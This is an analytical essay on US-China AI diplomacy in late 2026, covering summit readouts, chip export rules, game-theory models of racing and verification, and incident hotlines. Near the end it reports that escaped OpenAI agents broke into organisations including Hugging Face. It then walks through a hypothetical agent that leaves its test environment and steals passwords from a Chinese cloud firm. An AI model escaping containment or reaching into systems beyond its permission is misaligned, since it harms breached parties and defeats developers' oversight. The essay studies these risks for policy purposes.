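The White House does not seem to have published its own readout. It did publish *ICYMI* (2026), a page promoting an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen. The American account of the meeting therefore consists mostly of what Trump and Bessent told television interviewers, and some of it is available only second-hand.

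Trump said on Fox that he and Xi both supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules (News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026, relaying Reuters). This was a change from late September, when he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

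Earlier on 19 November, though, Trump had told the APEC gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews reported the disagreement in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's two statements are compatible if he accepts modest rules agreed with Xi but rejects rules from an international body. That position would allow an arrangement between the two countries, but hardly the globally applicable rules that Wang wanted.

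### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

Several accounts of Shenzhen mention an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from another Trump interview, with NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump reportedly said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in SI and thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition".

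BigGo's headline calls this an agreement between the leaders, but the quotation suggests only that both think guardrails are a good idea, which is much weaker than agreeing to build them. The Chinese readout does not mention guardrails.

Trump very likely said something about a minimum of guardrails, but the exact phrase is too uncertain to build an argument on. BigGo's article looks like a translation back into English, probably from Japanese. It converts dollar amounts into yen, and its quotations from Trump's opening remarks do not match the English in Ng's report. For example, Trump speaks of China's "limitless demand" for farm goods in one and its "insatiable appetite" in the other.

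### Did the presidents agree on military decisions?

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this very important. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report, in which he describes the understanding in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
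- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These wordings would restrict an army quite differently. Suppose a general orders an attack on a port, and 200 drones then choose their own targets there. A human launched the operation, which satisfies the last wording. The first would also require a human to take part in the drones' choices. But "involved" is a weak word, since an officer who only watches the drones on a screen is involved in some sense.

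No Chinese account of the meeting confirms the understanding. Neither Xinhua's Chinese text nor the official English readout mentions military decisions. Chinese and American officers also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) says they discussed safety at sea and in the air, and does not mention AI. The omission is only weak evidence against Bessent's account, because the talks began the day before the presidents met and presumably had a fixed agenda.

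Bessent is still probably right that the subject came up and that Xi did not object. Human control of AI is one of Beijing's own slogans, and China had already accepted it for nuclear weapons in 2024. That makes the Chinese silence harder to explain, since Beijing had little reason to hide an agreement on its own terms. Perhaps Xi said that humans should stay in charge, and Chinese officials thought the sentence about human control covered it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons appeared in the same words in both governments' readouts. Until the two governments publish a similar matching statement on this agreement, Bessent's account remains an American official's description of a conversation, and it does not establish which of his three versions the Chinese would recognise.

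### Did the November round take place?

As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date for the AI dialogue round due that month, EconoTimes reported. There appears to be no published report that the round took place.

Two other meetings in November are easy to mistake for this round of talks. One was a "political dialogue" in Beijing on 12 November, where American party representatives, businesspeople and strategists met Liu Haixing, who heads the Communist Party's international department. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes only general talk about relations. The other was a meeting of military officers in Shanghai.

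The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng, who had led the two teams in September, both travelled to Shenzhen, so they could also have talked about AI there without announcing it.

But the governments did announce a similar meeting. The Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in May to arrange tariff cuts, first met by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting six days later, according to Ng. If trade officials had also held a full session on AI, one of the governments would probably have mentioned it by early December. Most likely they held no separate round in November, or had only a short conversation that neither government thought worth reporting. In Shenzhen, Xi said communication between the two countries'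 teams should "keep pace" with the presidents, which may have been a mild complaint about this sort of delay.

If the round was delayed, so was the exchange of testing methods. That would be a poor start after only one meeting, but it would not end the dialogue, since the governments had set the deadline themselves and missing it broke no promise about AI itself.

### Chips that China cannot buy or rent

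Six days after Bessent's speech, on Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on renting computing power abroad. It was the day Trump left for Asia. (The department's own press release has Sunday's date on it.)

The rule addresses a fairly simple way around export controls. A company in Hangzhou that wants to train a model on Nvidia's best chips cannot import them, but it can rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. Controls on physical exports do not stop this because no chip enters China. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had complained about this to Congress, and the House had passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access.

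*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes two main parts of the rule. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify their end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach prohibited buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) calls it an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before dealing with public comments.

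Reports differ on when the change takes effect. Tang gives an immediate start, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a start after 90 days. Different parts may start on different dates, but neither report mentions this.

Brazil and Indonesia are also founding members of WAICO, the organisation China launched in July. The stated reason for the rule is smuggling, and nothing suggests that Washington was punishing them for joining. Their officials may still notice that working with China on AI brought training places while the United States was asking for more paperwork.

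According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce that another part of the government wrote their rules. Bessent had spoken openly of differences between the Treasury and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played them down on CNBC. The Treasury, which was in charge of talking to China about AI safety, had also just helped write the latest restriction on China's AI companies.

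The rule came out during a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia has said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Megaspeed's business shows the rule's main weakness, which is that it relies on data centres to identify their customers and report them honestly.

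Chinese companies can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, if the seller has a licence. Bessent told CNBC that this remained the best chip available to them after Trump took a "very firm line". He also said there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. His explanation fits Beijing's push for self-reliance, but Chinese companies also had less reason to buy an H200 if they could rent a better chip in Malaysia. If orders rise once the new rule makes renting difficult, that would suggest renting was part of the reason orders had been low.

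### The cyberattack charge

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. In the Reuters report, he does not identify the models, the attacks or the attackers.

If he meant Chinese intelligence agencies, he was accusing the government whose leader Trump had met the day before. If he meant criminals who had downloaded Chinese open-weight models, he was describing the danger that Thornton and Friedman had raised with Wang, which is a reason to work with Beijing.

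An American lead may help defenders to find flaws first, but it would not take the Chinese models away from such criminals.

### How Chinese officials responded

Chinese officials were restrained in public. The foreign ministry did call the spying allegations around the Huang affair "groundless" and "a smear", and Xi criticised trade protectionism in his APEC speech on 18 November. But the Shenzhen readout does not mention chips, renting computing power or AI-assisted attacks, and it does not respond to a rule that was three days old when the presidents met. Bessent's remark about dangerous models came the day after the readout, so the readout could not have mentioned it.

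The restraint fits the September AI talks in New York, which left out chip export controls. Stanciuc (2026) also reported this omission in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. If Xi raised export controls with Trump anyway, Chinese officials chose not to make that public.

Chinese companies' small orders for the H200 may be a more important response than any statement. A country that does not want to depend on American chips loses less when Washington restricts them, so it can respond politely.

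### How each side squares rivalry with cooperation

Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In New York he had spoken of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". In September, less than two weeks before he opened the AI talks, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

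This works well for the military understanding. A promise to have a human approve an attack burdens the leader in AI about as much as the follower, so neither gains much advantage over the other by keeping it.

It works less well for the incident channel. If Chinese officials warned Washington that a Chinese model had broken into foreign computers, they would give Bessent an example to cite in his next interview about dangerous Chinese models. American officials could avoid this by promising not to use such warnings in public or as grounds for new restrictions, but nobody has announced such a promise. The exchange on testing has a milder version of this problem, because a government that explains how it tests models also reveals which dangers it does not yet know how to test for.

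In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should make the list of cooperation longer and the list of problems shorter. They should manage differences they could not yet settle "constructively" and keep them from escalating. This approach lets China keep talking about AI risks while it objects to export controls and builds its own chips. Xi did not say how many restrictions the relationship could withstand, so it is unclear what would happen if Washington added another.

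### What people expect of Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Most of the unfinished business is about trade. The presidents have yet to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. BigGo reported that they had agreed in Shenzhen to extend the truce, but a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne treated the extension as a decision still to be made in Miami.

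George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. Trump also had a domestic reason to prefer soybeans, since his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, particularly in farming states.

Neither government has announced an AI agenda item for the Miami meeting. Bessent said only that he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". Without much negotiation, the presidents could usefully publish one sentence on military decisions, in both languages, and a date for the next round of the dialogue.

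## Can rivals cooperate on AI safety without trusting each other?

In one week in November, Washington tightened its chip restrictions and promoted its AI dialogue with Beijing, so it evidently thinks it can cooperate with a rival to some extent. Specialists disagree about how far this can go. Cooperation starts from a poor position because, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

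### Three answers

Ten days before the two governments published their September agreement, Palmer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Won’t Find Common Ground on AI Safety*, a column for *Foreign Policy*, rated the chances of useful agreement as low. The argument has four steps:

1. The two countries fear different things. America's technology elite worries about machines far cleverer than people, while Chinese officials worry about technical failures and about what AI does to politics and jobs. A government that wants to control superintelligence will want different rules from one that wants to protect young people's jobs.
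2. They have unequal power over their companies. Beijing can impose huge fines or cancel a stock-market listing. American companies can lobby and sue, and new rules would have to get through a divided Congress.
3. Chinese leaders often misunderstand these limits. If a president promised a rule and Congress blocked it, Beijing might see bad faith and lose interest in further talks.
4. The politics were bad. Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and China's state security minister was accusing American models of waging "cognitive war".

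The first step of the argument oversimplifies. China's 2025 safety framework recognises that AI could compete with humans for control, and Bessent's worries about AI are mostly practical. The second and third steps are much stronger, but they are better arguments against shared rules for companies than against a communication line for warnings. Shortly after the column appeared, the presidents agreed to set up such a line. Palmer had conceded that the two countries shared some problems, because the Chinese internet depends on many of the same ageing systems as the American one.

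Singer, writing in the same magazine a week before Palmer, accepts that the two countries distrust each other and looks for ways they can cooperate anyway. A dangerous model threatens both countries wherever it comes from. Neither country has tests that can reliably show a model is safe, and China's are less mature, so both would gain from better ones. Officials can compare their general approaches without revealing a model's inner workings or which tricks bring out its dangerous behaviour. American experts could explain, for example, how they decided who should have access to Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model. Singer would start with narrow measures on extreme risks, crises and verification tools, and expects each small agreement to make the next one easier.

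The last premise is the doubtful one, since the Geneva talks of 2024 led to no second meeting. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the delegations were badly matched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts. Better preparation could prevent that mismatch, but Beijing would still care about export controls.

Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reaches a conclusion close to Singer's in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists. Protecting children and helping workers who lose their jobs may be the least sensitive subjects, which suggests that Palmer's example of youth unemployment could be a topic for cooperation. Xiao also criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for not publishing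 a clear agenda of its own.

The third answer is that none of this is enough. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces as a recommendation and not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The reasoning is roughly this:

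1. Without government action, companies could build superintelligence by about 2030.
2. Nobody knows how to keep it under control, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks none of the default paths is safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.
3. Neither country will slow down alone, because the other could gain a dangerous lead.
4. Slightly stricter rules would leave both countries racing, so they have to slow down together.
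5. They can do this without trust, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's inspectors could audit. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build something decisive with them.

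The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants a stricter treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. It would cover clusters of as few as 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States and China would at first run the treaty's council together and decide unanimously.

Plan A's fourth premise is correct about the September agreement, which does not slow anyone down. The difficulty is getting from current policy to Plan A. Alexander admits that the scenario assumes a wise American government, while the real one opposes strong regulation. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development in their September dialogue, but the published results do not mention the subject. Alexander's best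 defence is that governments adopt large plans in a crisis, so somebody should have one ready.

Early forecasts of the summit were mostly right. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement, and Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought only narrower cooperation was possible. The presidents did agree to narrower cooperation, but the line exists mainly on paper, so it is weak evidence for Singer's view that small steps lead to larger ones.

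### Why each side races

Two governments can both fear an accident and still race towards it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why with a simple game between a leading country and a follower. With the United States and China in those roles, the payoffs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 2.5 each | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
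| **The United States races** | US 3.2, China 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan invented the inputs for illustration. Each country gets 1 point for surviving. Controlling the technology is worth another 4 points, which go to a country that races alone and which the two countries otherwise split evenly. Racing subtracts 0.8 points and holding back subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. If both hold back, each has a 90% chance of keeping 3 points, minus 0.2, for an expected score of 2.5. A country that races alone has an 80% chance of keeping 5 points, minus 0.8, for an expected score of 3.2.

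The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had held back.

The result depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race is. If a country put the chance of catastrophe from racing alone at 34% instead of 20%, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, it would gain nothing by starting to race when both were holding back. Above 34%, it would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Palmer's point about different fears applies to this estimate, because a government that considers loss of control science fiction will put the chance much lower. Comparing evidence about accidents could change the estimate without either side having to promise anything.

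Talk of a race can also encourage both sides to speed up. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese magazine *Beijing Review*, Paraná (2026) argues that if each side assumes any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to everyone.

### What detection and repetition change

Suppose both countries promise to hold back, and one secretly races. If the other finds out in time, it starts racing too, and the country that cheated gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the promise. A slightly higher chance can therefore deter cheating even if most attempts would go undetected, though anyone worried about those attempts will want a much higher chance of discovery.

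Discovering a secret project only helps if the honest country still has time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project begun after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one begun after two years in 5.7. As this time shrinks, the two countries have to pay for more monitoring, and after 18.9 months in Gan's example it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

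Plan A has a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures show a weakness in it, because the time to respond shortens as the supply of chips grows. An agreement that also limited new chips should therefore last longer. The figures rest on assumed values, so they cannot show that Plan A would fail.

Gan's game has a single round, but governments deal with each other repeatedly. If they played it every year, and one cheat ended cooperation for good, a government would earn 25 points from ten years of cooperation. Cheating in the first year would earn it 3.2 points, followed by nine years at 1.0, for a total of 12.2. This reasoning fails if both governments know which round is the last, because neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it. If the end is uncertain, a government should cooperate as long as it sees at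 least a 32% chance of another round.

Repeated dealings support small agreements much better than large ones. A government that hides an incident this year may receive no warning next year, which is a fair punishment. But if a government won the contest by secretly racing to superintelligence, its rival would have no later chance to punish it. Singer's method therefore suits the kind of cooperation he proposes, and supporters of Plan A have good reason to insist on inspectors.

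### Which kinds of research rivals could share

Cooperation can also do harm when nobody cheats, because joint work on safety may teach a rival something useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies four tests to find areas where this danger is low: whether the work could make the world's most advanced AI more capable, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Singer was one of the paper's 22 authors, so it is not independent support for his article.

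The authors compared four areas:

| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see sensitive equipment, or somebody hides a back door in the checking tool |
| Protocols | A common procedure for reporting incidents | A country bends the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build harmful systems |
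| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with hacking | The test methods improve the rival's models |

The paper rates verification and protocols as the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research tends to confirm claims about a system, so it is less likely to uncover new abilities. Developers can also publish the checking tools so that outsiders can look for back doors. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get a model to perform as well as it can. For example, asking models to "think step by step" improved their performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. The paper does not say that governments should avoid the riskier areas, and some tests, such as those for false or biased answers, are fairly harmless.

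The paper offers expert judgement about risks, with no experiments and no measurement of the benefits. Its distinctions are still useful for the exchange on testing that Bessent announced in November. Officials could agree on a protocol for test conditions, but they would have to be more careful with the prompts that produce the most dangerous answers.

### Checking a promise about AI

Research on verifying AI agreements has advanced faster than its use in data centres. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), notes that governments may refuse an agreement they cannot check, and tests several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions. Two papers from June 2026 deal with narrower problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what goes in and out of an AI computing cluster without relying on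 a processor that both sides would have to trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to determine from this record whether anyone had broken a rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the harder problem of checking limits on research itself, and warns that work on such checks could also help people evade them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), published a month later, sorts the methods for tracking and controlling chips, from inspections to export controls. It covers specialised AI chips, not consumer ones. It assesses only whether the methods are technically possible, so it does not settle whether Beijing would let American inspectors into a data centre that also serves the Chinese army. Gan cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also show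 it where to attack.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes switching off chips that nobody can monitor well enough and having inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is easier to check than almost anything else, but it would also shut down ordinary services running on those chips.

All these methods become less useful if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips. Alexander agrees, and thinks agreements without trust would become impossible once a university-sized computer was enough to train one. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find a way to do this, and wants penalties for spreading new discoveries. The project answers that Plan A already tries to slow this kind of progress, and that secrecy would make it harder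 for the public to judge the risks.

### An American agent in a Chinese cloud

The incident channel requires much less than any of these treaties, because the two governments need only pass on a warning. An incident close to the kind it would cover has already happened. In 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into organisations including Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Xiao adds that Z.ai's open-source Chinese model helped to contain the break-in.

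Suppose the next victim is a cloud company in Hangzhou. The times below are invented, and each step includes something the two governments would have to settle beforehand.

1. At 2 a.m. in San Francisco, laboratory staff notice that an agent has left its test environment, and they stop it. Its logs show that it spent five hours in the Chinese company's systems and copied some customers' passwords. Nothing has broken. Does a break-in without damage count as an incident?
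2. At 2:30 the laboratory calls its lawyers. Whether it also calls the government depends on the rules for companies. How quickly must they report, to which office, and can the government punish them for what they admit?
3. By 4:00 an American duty officer has a report that is probably correct. Who can send a warning at that hour without waking the president, and how certain must they be? An officer who waits for complete certainty will often be too late.
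4. At 4:30 the officer writes the message. It should include the time, the system affected, whether the agent has stopped and how to recognise its traces. What may the sender leave out?
5. In Beijing it is 8:30 in the evening. Who is on duty there, how do they know the message is genuine, and how soon must they acknowledge it?
6. The Chinese officials tell the cloud company, which changes the passwords and looks for anything the agent left behind. Which other agencies may see the warning, and who informs the company's customers in Malaysia?
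7. Chinese investigators want to know whether this was really an accident. What evidence does Washington owe them, and how long will Beijing wait before it retaliates or makes a public accusation?
8. The laboratory offers to send a second agent to clean up after the first. Beijing would surely refuse, so may either country ever enter the other's systems without permission, even to help?
9. A month later the cloud company is safe again. Do the two governments write a joint account, and may either of them publish it?

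Bucknall and colleagues cover part of this list, saying that an incident standard has to specify the type and size of incident that people must report, what information they share, and with whom. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and points out that steps 2 and 3 are difficult because companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments have the authority.

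Step 4 could be the hardest. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in software that both countries use, a full explanation would help the Chinese company fix it. It would also show Chinese hackers how to attack any American company that had not yet fixed it. American spies might be using the same flaw. The officer could first share a temporary fix and hold back the technical details until most users had installed a permanent one. The two governments should agree on that delay in advance, or the missing details will look like concealment.

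An early warning is good evidence that an intrusion was an accident. A spy agency that had broken into a Chinese company's systems would be unlikely to reveal itself before anyone noticed, although it might claim it was an accident after the company discovered the intrusion. The same message is therefore much more convincing at 4:30, before the cloud company has seen anything, than two days later. Without a warning, the company would find stolen passwords and traces of American involvement, and Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

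### What the older hotlines did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The hotline that opened in August 1963 was a teleprinter link. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators time to work and left a record. The agreement did not require either leader to use the hotline, but they did. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. He was alerting a rival to his own side's actions before they could be misread, which is close to the purpose of the AI channel.

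The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required a country to report any accident that could set off one of its nuclear weapons and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each side also had to tell the other if its warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version might require a government to report a runaway agent, have it stopped and ask about suspicious activity before responding. The September agreement has none of these duties, and governments would find them harder to carry out for AI because most agents, unlike nuclear weapons, belong to private companies.

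A case from February 2023 is less encouraging. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, although the two ministries had had a telephone link for about 15 years. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. American officials tend to see such a line as a safeguard for times of tension, whereas Beijing has often treated contact between the two armed forces as dependent on good relations.

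The refusal shows why the AI channel should carry written warnings, which arrive even when a minister declines a phone call. Technical staff could acknowledge each warning automatically, without implying that Beijing accepts the American account. The two governments could also send a test message every day, so that they would notice if the channel went silent.

Chinese officials may dislike being compared to the Soviet Union. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing. When reminded how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

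### Buying time and leaking secrets

Each country suspects the other of using safety talks to get ahead. Many Americans fear that China will keep them talking while it catches up. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

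The American fear is reasonable if the subject is a slowdown. Alexander expects China to accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The blogger Dave Friedman (not the columnist who met Wang) turns this into a serious objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment backed by inspections. Better monitoring cannot resolve this, because the two sides would disagree about who should be ahead.

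In Gan's model, the United States could pause for 12 months before losing a six-month lead, because a follower that copies much of its progress from the leader slows down when the leader stops. If China had as many chips as the United States, the lead would be gone after a pause of only 4.4 months. A pause would therefore be riskier for Washington after it had sold China large numbers of advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment's article also rejects any trade of chips for Chinese safety promises.

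The fear of delay makes little sense for an incident channel or an exchange on testing, since neither stops anyone from training models. Talks could still give China time indirectly if Washington put off new restrictions to preserve goodwill. Xiao asks for something similar: no new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. But the November rule on renting chips did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting three days later, so Washington has had little need to delay restrictions so far.

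Leaks are a more practical problem. An American expert who explains how to test a model for hacking skills may also show a Chinese developer how to improve them. Singer's rule of comparing general approaches and withholding the details would prevent most of this. Official talks would also add little to what researchers in the two countries already share. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. Government experts could still reveal more than academics, because they know things that academics don't.

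Sometimes a country gains by giving a safety method to its rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if no rogue Soviet officer could set off a bomb, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A reliable way of keeping AI agents inside their test environments might be worth sharing for the same reason. But a laboratory that can contain its agents better can also risk building more capable ones, whereas permissive action links did not make Soviet bombs more powerful.
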